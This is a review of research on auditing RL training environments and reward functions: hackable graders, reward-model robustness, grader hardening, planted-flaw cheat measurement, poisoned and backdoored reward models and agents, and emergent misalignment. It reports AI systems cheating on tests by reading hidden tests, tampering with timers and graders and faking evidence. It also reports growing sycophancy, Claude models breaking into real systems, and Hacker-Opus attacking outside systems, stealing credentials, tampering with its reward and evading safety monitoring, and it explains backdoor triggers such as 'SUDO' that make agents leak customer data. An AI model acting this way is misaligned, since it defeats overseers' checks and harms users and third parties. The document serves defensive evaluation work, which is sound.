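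Auriel W describes how broken software can teach an agent bad habits. In one example, a simulated customer database returns old data when it is busy. A sales agent makes sensible decisions based on that data, gets punished for them, and learns to send generic emails instead of using the database properly. In another, the environment silently returns a default value when a request takes too long, so the agent learns that certain actions always succeed. Rounding can also hide the difference between a great action and a mediocre one by giving both a reward of 1.0. Auriel W advises making the environment stop with an error and excluding the attempt from training.

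As a rule of thumb, the post also recommends fixing the environment first if it causes more than 5 percent of attempts to fail. This threshold comes from experience of reading thousands of attempts, and the right one surely depends on what score a failure produces. For example, suppose an agent solves 5 percent of tasks and the environment fails on 50 of 1,000 attempts. If those failures all score 0, the agent loses two or three deserved rewards, but if they all score 1, it gets 50 false rewards and only about 48 real ones.

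The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sensible way to screen tasks. The developers pooled their own coding tasks with tasks from vendors and open collections. Model-based judges reviewed the problem statement, reference solution and tests, and the developers ran tasks through the same submission and grading steps that training would use. They discarded tasks that failed validation. Using the real grading steps matters because a solution can pass on the supplier's machine but fail after the training system extracts it and applies it elsewhere. Submitting a reference solution this way would probably have exposed the conflict over the upload server, but it would not show whether the tests accept other correct solutions.

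### Reward Auditor

A reward model trained on people's preferences has no reference solution to run, so developers usually test it on pairs of answers and report how often it gives the better one the higher score. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this accuracy figure hides weaknesses. Suppose the better answer leads by 2 points, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88, and a few typing errors in the prompt shrink the lead to 0.5 points and the confidence to 0.62. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy doesn't show this large and unjustified drop in confidence.

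Reward Auditor tests whether a reward model's confidence falls when the prompt or answers are changed. It makes ten kinds of change that the model might meet in use. Five affect the prompt, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation or an irrelevant web link. The other five affect the answers, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding length or translating the text. For each pair of answers, Reward Auditor subtracts the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. It then calculates an effect size by dividing the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls.

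To test whether a fall could be due to chance, the method randomly flips the signs of the differences many times. If the change had no systematic effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the flipped data would often show an average fall as large as the real one. If *c* of *B* flipped versions produce a test statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (*c* + 1) / (*B* + 1). The method also corrects for running ten tests, since one might look significant by luck. A reward model fails if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses.

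Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on ordinary chat and report that 21 failed on both prompt changes and answer changes. Their detailed results are somewhat milder, showing significant drops on both kinds of change for 15 models, on answer changes alone for seven, and on neither for four. Either way, most of the models had a weakness that an accuracy figure would not have shown. Answer changes generally did more harm than prompt changes, and the models were steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

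Translation and synonyms caused the most problems. Some of this may be reasonable behaviour, because a synonym can make an answer less precise, and a translated answer may be in a language the user didn't ask for. A buyer should read some of the altered pairs before concluding that the reward model is at fault.

The researchers also checked whether the audit predicts training results. They chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on altered data. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its altered-data policy did against its clean-data policy, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is encouraging, but models chosen from the two ends of the scale tend to show a stronger correlation than a random sample would. The training also used the same kinds of alteration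 as the audit, so the result is weak evidence about other weaknesses.

Reward Auditor tests repeatability more than accuracy. It checks whether a reward model's preference holds when the wording changes, so a model that confidently scores the worse answer higher both before and after the change will pass. The method also needs continuous scores, so it doesn't suit a language-model judge that only picks a winner. Zang and colleagues tested only text and left agents to future work. Small disturbances in tool results could build up over the many steps of a long agent task, and altering a single prompt and answer doesn't test for that.

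## Whether an agent can earn the score without doing the task

A grader can score every output in a test set correctly and still give full marks to a bad output that someone would write only to get a high score. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, call a verifier hackable if an agent can earn the full reward without genuinely satisfying the instruction. Measuring a verifier's accuracy on the outputs an agent ordinarily writes doesn't show whether it is hackable. That depends on whether a bad output with a high score exists and whether the agent can find it.

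Suppose a policy produces an output that exploits a flaw in the reward function once in 5,000 attempts. A test on 1,000 of its outputs would miss the flaw about 82 percent of the time. But even in their small experiments, Chen and colleagues scored 20,480 attempts, of which about four would exploit the flaw at that rate. An exploit, unlike a random grading error, can become more common after training rewards it once.

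### Where the flaws lie

The simplest flaw is an answer left where the agent can find it. Coding tasks usually come from real repositories, whose history may contain the later fix. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent 60 times on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of hard coding tasks, with access to the history and the internet. The agent passed 39 times, but in 19 of the 60 attempts it had looked up the fix or read the hidden tests. With the history removed and the network cut off, it passed 30 times and the researchers found no cheating. So the agent could probably have solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

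Other graders check too little. A programmer who has just fixed a bug usually writes a test to show that the fix works, and has no reason to consider wrong fixes that might also pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes a "query rewriter" that was accepted even though it was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Sometimes the agent can alter the grader or the things it measures. KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast programs for graphics processors, originally timed each program with a clock the program could tamper with, so a slow program could appear extremely fast. In another task, which required setting up a virtual display, Zhong and colleagues found three independent ways that agents faked evidence of the display.

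Wording can sway a learned judge. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was trained against a fixed reward model, its rate of sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees) rose from 34.1 to 67.6 percent. In a separate summarising task, its average output grew from 142 to 341 tokens (words or pieces of words), while similarity to the reference summaries rose only slightly. The exact rates may not carry over to newer models, but they show how far training can move a model toward whatever its judge rewards.

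The training software can also introduce a flaw. Liu and colleagues found that popular training systems often repair an agent's malformed commands before running them, so if the attempt succeeds, the agent is rewarded for the malformed commands too. In one of their runs, the agent's formatting broke down and training collapsed after 42 passes through the tasks, even though the grader required a properly submitted answer. Checking the agent's output before repairing it prevented the collapse.

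### Attacking the grader on purpose

In an adversarial audit, the auditor asks a capable model to get a high score without doing the task, then checks whether each high score came from an exploit. A person or another model repairs the grader and makes sure legitimate solutions still pass. The auditor then repeats the attack, because fixing one exploit often leaves others.

Zhong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to attack 1,968 tasks from five collections of terminal tasks, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. The models could see the task but not the grader's source code. They passed 4,848 times, and a judge model classed about three quarters of the passes as hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no false alarms. At least one exploit was found in 323 tasks (16 percent), including 13 of the 89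 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

In October 2026, a larger team that included all six of these researchers published *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which reports higher figures, with exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22 percent) and in 47 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. The new figures appear to be a recount of the same attacks, because both papers report the same three attackers, 4,848 passes and 3,632 hacks, and both find 238 exploitable tasks in a collection called SETA. The whole difference is in the Terminal-Bench family, where the earlier paper counts 85 exploitable tasks and the later one counts 171, perhaps because the researchers merged duplicate tasks differently. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the exploitable share is 15 percent in the earlier paper and 53 percent in the later one, so quoting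 either figure alone could mislead.

According to Zhong and colleagues, Hao Wang and colleagues at Berkeley described seven attack patterns in April 2026 that succeeded nearly every time across eight benchmarks. Wang and colleagues later built an auditing tool, BenchJack, that found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. All of these audits measure what a determined attacker can do, which is the right way to test a grader, but they don't measure how often a model would cheat without being asked.

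### Telling an exploit from a solution

An attacker that passes the tests may have solved the task. The first version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, from June 2026, counted such solutions as hacks, which raised its headline figure. Claude Sonnet 4 attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, labelled as what it must not submit. Of the 127 patches it wrote, 25 passed. These covered 14 of the 49 tasks, a rate of 28.6 percent.

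The current version, from November, compares every passing patch with the correct fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the correct fix, which leaves 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4 percent.

Hiding the correct fix from the attacker makes the problem worse. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked without seeing it, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31 percent) were the correct fix. The model may have remembered some fixes from its training data, but a fix only a line or two long may also be the easiest way to pass.

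The result depends on which model attempts the exploits and what counts as one. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in an average of 57.8 percent of the tasks over three runs when it could see part of the official fix, more than twice the rate for Sonnet 4. Without that help, it found them in 32.0 percent. These rates include patches that behave differently from the official fix but may still be correct, since a bug can have several good fixes. Counting only patches that differ on a case described in the bug report lowers the rates with part of the fix visible to 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5 and 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe the same 49 tasks as 8 percent or 58 percent exploitable, so a buyer should ask which model was used, what it could see and what counted as a success.

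Agents also pass with wrong fixes when nobody has told them to cheat. The audit examined 873 successful attempts from the data behind an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4 percent of them, the patch behaved differently from the correct fix on a case in the bug report. A reviewing model classified 6.9 percent of the 873 as wrong fixes, and the other model reviews gave shares between 6.4 and 10.5 percent. No person labelled these cases, so the figures depend on the accuracy of the reviewing models.

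Giving a grader deliberately spoiled outputs can reveal flaws that an attacking agent misses. On a set of science tasks, an agent had an hour per task to beat the grader and failed on all 61 tasks that it finished. But when the correct outputs were spoiled, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, five of 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the actual answers were missing. Spoiling outputs needs no attacking model, and a buyer can use it to test any grader that scores a file of results.

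### Repairing the grader

Repairs often make the grader reject correct solutions. In the same audit, Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9 percent) rejected the correct fix. Asking a model whether the repairs worked did not help much. In one run, a judge model reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were now safe, but running the tests confirmed only one. Running each new test on both the correct fix and the exploit takes little compute and, in most cases, shows whether the repair worked.

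Zhong and colleagues automate the whole cycle of attacking, fixing and retesting a grader. In each round, a "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to beat the grader, a "fixer" model edits the grader, and a "solver" model attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the edit only if the solver passes. The hacker is allowed to read the grader's source code, which helps it find flaws that a stronger attacker might find without the code.

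A test of this method on 77 terminal tasks used Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the results. Its attack success rate fell from 39 to 17 percent, but the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. The second drop matters to anyone who plans to train on these tasks, because every rejected honest solution is a missed reward.

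Their KernelBench experiment shows that one reference solution is not enough to validate a repair. To save time, they replaced the solver with a single reference program. That program didn't use the standard way of submitting custom code, although the task instructions recommend it, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. In one later round the fixer tried the blocked method itself, saw it fail and narrowed the defence, but in the following rounds the broad version was copied back from other tasks. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defences, 98 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

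Zeng and colleagues improved the method in two ways. They first moved the grader into a separate sandbox and copied over only the files that the task asks the agent to produce, so the agent could no longer touch the grader directly. They also required each repair to pass a review, accept a collection of known honest solutions and let a fresh solver succeed. GPT-5.6-Luna made the repairs on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked them. The results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of attempts, were:

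| Type of attempt | Original | Separate sandbox | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt passes | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Attack without help succeeds | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attack with published exploits as hints succeeds | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attack with the grader's source code succeeds | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

The weaker model's repairs to the grader worked quite well against a stronger model that couldn't see the grader, and they reduced honest passes only slightly. Without the three checks on each repair, honest passes would have fallen to 71.2 percent. But an attacker with the source code still beat the repaired grader most of the time.

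Which row matters for training is debatable. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent in training normally sees only the task and its working environment. But an agent that receives thousands of scores can learn a lot about a grader without reading it, and if the environment is open source, its code may be in the agent's earlier training data. The risk probably lies between 12 and 63 percent, so a cautious buyer should let the auditor read the code.

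A few failed attacks are also limited evidence that a task can't be exploited. Before Zeng and colleagues repaired their three sets of tasks, Opus 5 could exploit 295 of the tasks without help. After the repairs, it failed in all three of its attempts on 201 of those 295. But an exploit that works one time in five would go undetected in three attempts about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a training run may make many more attempts at each task.

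Some tasks cannot be fixed. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as that of an ordinary deletion, so a grader that inspects only the result cannot detect whether the agent skipped the overwriting.

A learned reward model has no code to patch, so Beigi and colleagues use a different approach. They train a hacker model to earn high scores from the reward model, and an auditor network to recognise the hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activity. During the real training run, the reward becomes

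reward = original score × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

where γ sets how severely doubt reduces the score. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, this cut sycophancy from 67.6 to 36.4 percent, close to where it had started, and the model stayed about as helpful. The method needs the reward model's weights, so it can't protect a trainer who has only a remote endpoint.

### Counting exploits with planted flaws

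Auditors struggle to measure how often a model exploits a grader, because somebody has to decide which successes count as exploits. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this problem by planting the flaws. They wrap an existing environment in a layer that every action passes through. For each planted flaw, they write a function that returns 1 if an action uses it and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour. In a word game, for example, the layer adds a simulated file system with the solution in a hidden file, and any attempt to read that file counts as a hack.

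One study tested 12 models on 21 games with four kinds of flaw. The average cheating rate ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, but a model's average is a poor guide to how often it exploits any particular flaw. GLM-5.1 read an opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of trials when it could, but tampered with them in only 5.7 percent. In an experiment on difficulty with five of the models, most cheated more as the games got harder. This is a problem for training, which needs tasks the policy often fails.

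Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, then applied the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks. They put the solution and tests in a folder with a note explaining what they were, and software recorded every access. With only a general warning against unintended shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 15.9 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 59.8 percent. Gemini's rate was lower without the warning, at 47.7 percent. When the prompt forbade reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files, but Gemini still did in 16.3 percent of runs.

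The method counts accesses exactly, but not every access is clearly cheating. Claude Opus 5 once read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, but the software still recorded a hack. The rates also exclude exploits of any flaw the researchers didn't plant, so they are more likely to underestimate reward hacking in general than to overestimate it.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the specification. Of these four, GLM-5.2 cheated least on ImpossibleBench but most on the planted flaws in the terminal tasks. An audit with one model or one kind of flaw may therefore be a poor guide to another.

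These rates affect how soon a flaw will turn up in training. If a policy used an exploit in 15.9 percent of its attempts at a task, about three quarters of its groups of eight attempts would contain at least one exploit. At 1 percent, only about 8 percent of groups would. But a low starting rate offers limited reassurance, since each rewarded exploit can raise it. A buyer can plant a flaw in a copy of a purchased environment to measure how often its own policy exploits it. Planted flaws can also test an auditor, because one who misses half of them has probably missed some of the real ones too.

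### Whether weak tests harm training

Surprisingly, training on exploitable graders had almost no effect on model quality in the best-controlled experiment. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about 105 extra tests per task, with everything else the same. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated each run with five random seeds.

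On new tasks, the main model did only 0.20 percentage points better after training on the extra tests (90 percent confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74), even though the original tests had inflated its reward during training by 8.37 points. Zhang judged that about 48 percent of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong.

The false rewards did little damage because the model didn't learn to earn more of them. They stayed at about 15 percent of all rewards throughout training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang also doubled the length of training for two other models and found no growth in the share of false rewards, although the result for one model was too imprecise to rule growth out. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, false rewards became more common until the verifier rewarded almost everything.

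Liu and colleagues found a larger effect in agents. They began with 17,861 coding tasks that had passed the usual check, in which the tests reject the original bug and accept the correct fix. A model wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the grader. At least one of these patches earned full reward on 5,351 of the tasks (30 percent). They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks, requiring each new test to accept the correct fix and to follow from the bug report or the software's established behaviour.

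They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. With the stronger tests, it solved 59.1 percent of a held-out set by step 200. With the original tests, it never got above 55.5 percent, even by step 350. A buyer who compared the two graders by their training rewards would have chosen the worse one, because by step 250 the model had apparently mastered 40.9 percent of the tasks with the original tests but only 29.0 percent with the stronger ones.

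The results are compatible. Every task in the comparison by Liu and colleagues had tests known to accept a wrong patch, while Zhang's audit flagged only 77 of 250 tasks. The agents also worked on long tasks in real repositories, which allow many more plausible mistakes than a short exercise does. But most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use only one training run per setting, so luck may explain part of the gap. It is reasonable to conclude that weak tests can hurt agents, but nobody has measured well by how much.

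Neither experiment covers the worst case, an agent that learns to tamper with its grader. Zhang searched the rewarded programs for signs of deliberate cheating and found none, and Liu and colleagues had already blocked access to the repository history and the network. Rewarding such tampering during training could also change how the model behaves on other tasks, which is a safety concern.

Zhang's method for finding weak tests is useful even if the harm is uncertain. Before training, the model writes 16 solutions to each task. The auditor takes the solutions that pass the original tests and measures what share of them fail the extra tests. This share predicted which tasks would produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks the method flagged, 45.9 percent of rewards went to programs that failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. About half of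 the false rewards came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so a buyer with little time could start by repairing those.

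## Whether the reward function is safe to use

Suppose a company wants to train a customer-service agent and supplies a reward function that gives 1 for every ticket the agent closes and 0 for every ticket left open. The score is exact and repeatable, and it may look sensible on ordinary conversations because agents mostly close tickets after solving the problem. The function could still be unsafe in three ways, which need different tests. Its code could damage the systems that run it or steal data from them. The function could reward harmful conduct, either openly or only when a hidden trigger appears. Training on it could also make the model behave worse on unrelated tasks.

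### Running the supplier's code

The grader must check the ticket system to see whether a ticket is closed, and a supplier may ask for a login to the whole system because that is convenient. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. This grader needs to read the status of the test tickets, but it doesn't need access to customers' addresses, the refund tool or the trainer's other files. Sandbox limits, such as OpenAI's ban on network access for Python graders, isolate the code to limit the damage if it turns out to be malicious.

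A downloaded reward model needs the same precautions, even though it looks like data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers. An attacker can put malware in a model's files that runs when the model is loaded. Malware scanners can look for this. An attacker can also train a harmful behaviour into the weights, which a malware scan won't find because there is no malicious code.

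An environment must also protect the outside world from the agent. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks its partners to run such tests in a hardened sandbox that can reach only the model's own interface, to keep the access keys outside the sandbox, and to verify this setup before every evaluation. These incidents happened during evaluations, but a purchased training environment could have the same fault. A buyer should try to reach the internet from inside the environment before trusting the vendor's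 description.

### Rewards that openly pay for harm

A perfectly isolated grader can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a grader rewards closed tickets, and eight rollouts deal with a customer who is owed a refund, which in some cases only a human employee can approve. In three, the agent solves the problem and closes the ticket. In two, it falsely tells the customer that no refund is possible and closes the ticket when the customer gives up. In the other three, it correctly hands the case to an employee, which leaves the ticket open. GRPO gives the two deceptive rollouts an advantage of about 0.77, the same as the three real solutions, and gives the three honest handovers about −1.29.

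A buyer can discover this before training by writing the deceptive conversation and the honest handover by hand and scoring both with the reward function. Sampling conversations from the untrained policy is not enough, because the policy may not deceive anyone yet.

The closest published experiment rewarded user satisfaction instead of closed tickets. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a language model to predict how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they liked advice that pleased them now and harmed them later. In one example, a 23-year-old who hoped to work as a fashion model asked about smoking to stay thin, and the AI answered "Go for it!" When a stressed new parent asked about smoking, the AI gave much more careful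 advice.

The study measured how much more a model encouraged harm among gameable users than among other users. Three of the five Qwen models started with no gap, but their gaps later differed widely, and the 4-billion-parameter model's gap eventually exceeded those of the two smaller models. Most of the existing safety benchmarks tested did not predict which models would become harmful.

Larger models weren't reliably safer. They exploited gameable users less when the prompt presented the AI as a therapist (rank correlation with size −0.84), but more when it presented the AI as a general assistant (+0.81). Further tests suggested that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, such as a description of a vulnerable user, but are also better at detecting from a user's writing that the user wants approval. A supplier's evidence that a reward was harmless for one model in one role is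 therefore weak evidence that it will be harmless for a different model or role. The users were simulated and the models were small by current standards, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere.

The satisfaction reward permitted harmful advice but didn't require it. Asking the user a question also raised the score in both advice settings, for instance, so a model could improve without encouraging anyone to smoke. The ticket reward offers fewer harmless ways to score well. When the agent can't solve the problem itself, it can get a 1 only by closing the ticket improperly. The company could fix that case by also rewarding a justified handover.

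### Reward models with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In a reward model, it makes bad outputs score highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed how a dishonest annotator could plant one. The annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret word such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Training on enough of these pairs produces a reward model for which

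r(x, safe answer) > r(x, harmful answer)

r(x + trigger, safe answer) < r(x + trigger, harmful answer)

Researchers simulated the attack by altering part of an open dataset of human preferences. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75 to 44 percent when the trigger was present. At 4 percent poisoning, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, so the model preferred the harmful answer more than twice as often as the safe one. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed normal even at 10 percent poisoning, so a buyer who tested the reward model on ordinary pairs of answers would have seen nothing wrong.

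Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the policy was harder. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5 percent of the data, although less was enough with longer training or a narrower topic. The experiment also assumed that the trainer would reuse the poisoned prompts during reinforcement learning. A policy can't learn to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training prompts, so a buyer who downloads a poisoned reward model and trains only on its own prompts is probably much safer than the reward model's accuracy suggests. But if the company in the ticket example trains on real tickets, any customer can write the trigger into one.

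Newer work supports the distinction between learning a poisoned preference and acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and 10 percent of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. Both models learned to prefer the hostile answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30 percent of the time for one model and 7 percent for the other.

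Attackers don't need a fixed trigger word. *GREAT* (2025) studies triggers based on emotional wording, which are meant to work even with phrasings absent from the poisoned data. In customer service, such a backdoor could respond to angry customers in general, and deleting one suspicious word from the training prompts would not remove it.

### Poisoned tasks and a correct verifier

An attacker can also poison the tasks without changing the grader. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attached a harmful request to a mathematics problem. The prompt instructed the model to pick a random number and, depending on the result, either answer both parts or refuse immediately. A model that refused got no reward because it never reached the mathematics, while one that complied with the harmful request could go on to solve the problem and earn a reward of 1. The reward therefore favored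 compliance, even though the verifier checked the mathematics correctly every time.

About 200 poisoned tasks, roughly 2 percent of the training data, were enough for the attack to work. With the trigger, the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the poisoned data produced harmful answers 67.1 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for the version trained on clean mathematics tasks. Without the trigger, the two versions had almost the same safety scores (33.2 and 33.5) and mathematics scores (65.0 and 64.7). The tested defences reduced the attack's success by only about 10 percent on average. Still, this attack is easier to spot than a poisoned reward model, because the trigger is a long set of instructions and each poisoned task contains a harmful request. A buyer could well find it by reading the tasks or searching them for harmful requests, but would miss it by checking only the verifier.

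Backdoors are more dangerous in agents because agents can act. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent for a simulated shop, trained on about 4,000 recorded conversations. In 200 of these, the agent sent private customer data to an outside server after a trigger appeared. The trained agent leaked data in 99.7 percent of tests with the trigger. The researchers then gave it three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding it for completing each task. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, but it still leaked data in 99.6 percent of tests with the trigger. The reward did nothing to discourage the leak because the trigger never appeared during this training. A reward for closed tickets wouldn't have penalised the leak even if the trigger had appeared.

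A purchased environment can introduce the same problem even if nobody alters the training data directly. In another experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, the attacker controlled one of the shop's tools, whose output contained an instruction to leak the customer's details. A stronger model obeyed it while producing example conversations, and a smaller model was then trained on those conversations. The instruction worked on the smaller model 17 percent of the time before this training and every time afterwards. Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, did poorly at finding the poisoned examples. The best caught 20.8 percent of the poisoned shop conversations but also flagged 50.3 percent of the clean ones, often because customers mentioned addresses or credit cards.

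### Searching for the trigger

Detection methods have improved a lot, but few suit a reward model that outputs only a number. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner for language models that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of these examples, then looks for signs of a trigger in the model's outputs and attention, the part of its computation that relates words to each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a method of this kind found 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. A buyer could try this on a generative reward model, which writes text, but an ordinary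 reward model produces no text in which memorised examples could appear.

Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It did so in none of 16 cases where the attacker knew about the method and hid the change in another part of the network. The second result is more relevant to a buyer who suspects deliberate sabotage, because the method is published and an attacker could know about it.

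*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models directly. In one example, a reward model correctly prefers California to Georgia as the state that produces the most peaches, but adding "SUDO" to the question reverses the preference. The paper proposes a detector that breaks the reward model's internal activity into simpler features and learns from examples of flipped preferences which features are unusually active in those cases. A buyer who has no idea what the trigger looks like therefore has little to train the detector on.

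*ToxScreen* (2026) reports that defenders can recover triggers under realistic conditions, but warns that the most dangerous triggers depend on the model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words. Testing provably cannot find some backdoors. Buyers therefore shouldn't treat a clean scan as a guarantee, and should prefer reward models whose preference data comes from a known source.

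Limiting what the trained agent can do also helps. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that an agent must eventually carry out a particular command, whatever the trigger was. The paper recommends sandboxes, minimal permissions, lists of allowed actions and human approval for risky ones. If the customer-service agent can't contact unknown servers, the leak that Boisvert and colleagues trained into their agent fails, even if nobody finds the trigger. The agent could still misuse a permitted channel, such as email.

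### Effects on the model's other behaviour

A flawed reward function can do wider damage even if nobody has tampered with it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in the company's real training environments also became misaligned on other tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Eshuijs and colleagues' summary of the study, the effect appeared in both safety evaluations and realistic agent tasks. More varied safety training reduced it, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits the unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with breaking rules. Eshuijs and colleagues also say that outsiders can't easily reproduce the result because the models are closed and the company published few training details. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security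 Institute followed up the study with open code in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and, as the title suggests, found some of the effect.

Anthropic published a more extreme experiment in August 2026. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's larger models, on 80 real environments with known flaws. Either a model had already hacked the environment in a real training run, or a quality review had found that a model could. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

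The researchers then placed Hacker-Opus in simulated cybersecurity tasks, some based on recent real incidents. Another language model made up the results of Hacker-Opus's commands, so the commands could not harm real systems. In one task, the instructions said that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target, but Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In another, it attacked the server that supplied its software packages, stole credentials, moved through the computing cluster and tried to take over the grader. In a third, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked the site, found that it appeared real, and then attacked it to get the answer key.

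The model also tampered with its own reward function, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Its written reasoning was strongly focused on getting a high score. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the cybersecurity simulations, and none of the public Claude models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree.

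However, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving could not earn a reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. The training seems to have produced a model that would do almost anything for a score, a narrower problem than general hostility. A customer-service agent with the same habit might be pleasant and honest in most conversations but deceive customers when a ticket was hard to close.

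### How far the experiment reaches

The researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows what a high rate of reward hacking can do. It doesn't show that one bad reward function among hundreds of good ones would have a similar effect, and Anthropic's production models are some evidence that it wouldn't. A review in spring 2026 found problems in more than 10 percent of the company's environments, and some flawed ones still got through afterwards, yet the production models behaved much better than Hacker-Opus in the same simulations. But they also had other safety training, which may explain part of the difference.

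The company with the ticket reward falls between these cases. It has only one reward function, but if it trains on nothing else, a large share of the rewards could come from hacking. The Hacker-Opus experiment can't show whether repeating one trick would teach a narrower habit than exploiting 80 different flaws.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward hacking, because the earlier checkpoint had also received less reinforcement learning. Comparing the final model with one given the same amount of training on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the two effects. The simulations may also have affected the model's behaviour, although its willingness to attack systems that it had called real counts against a harmless explanation.

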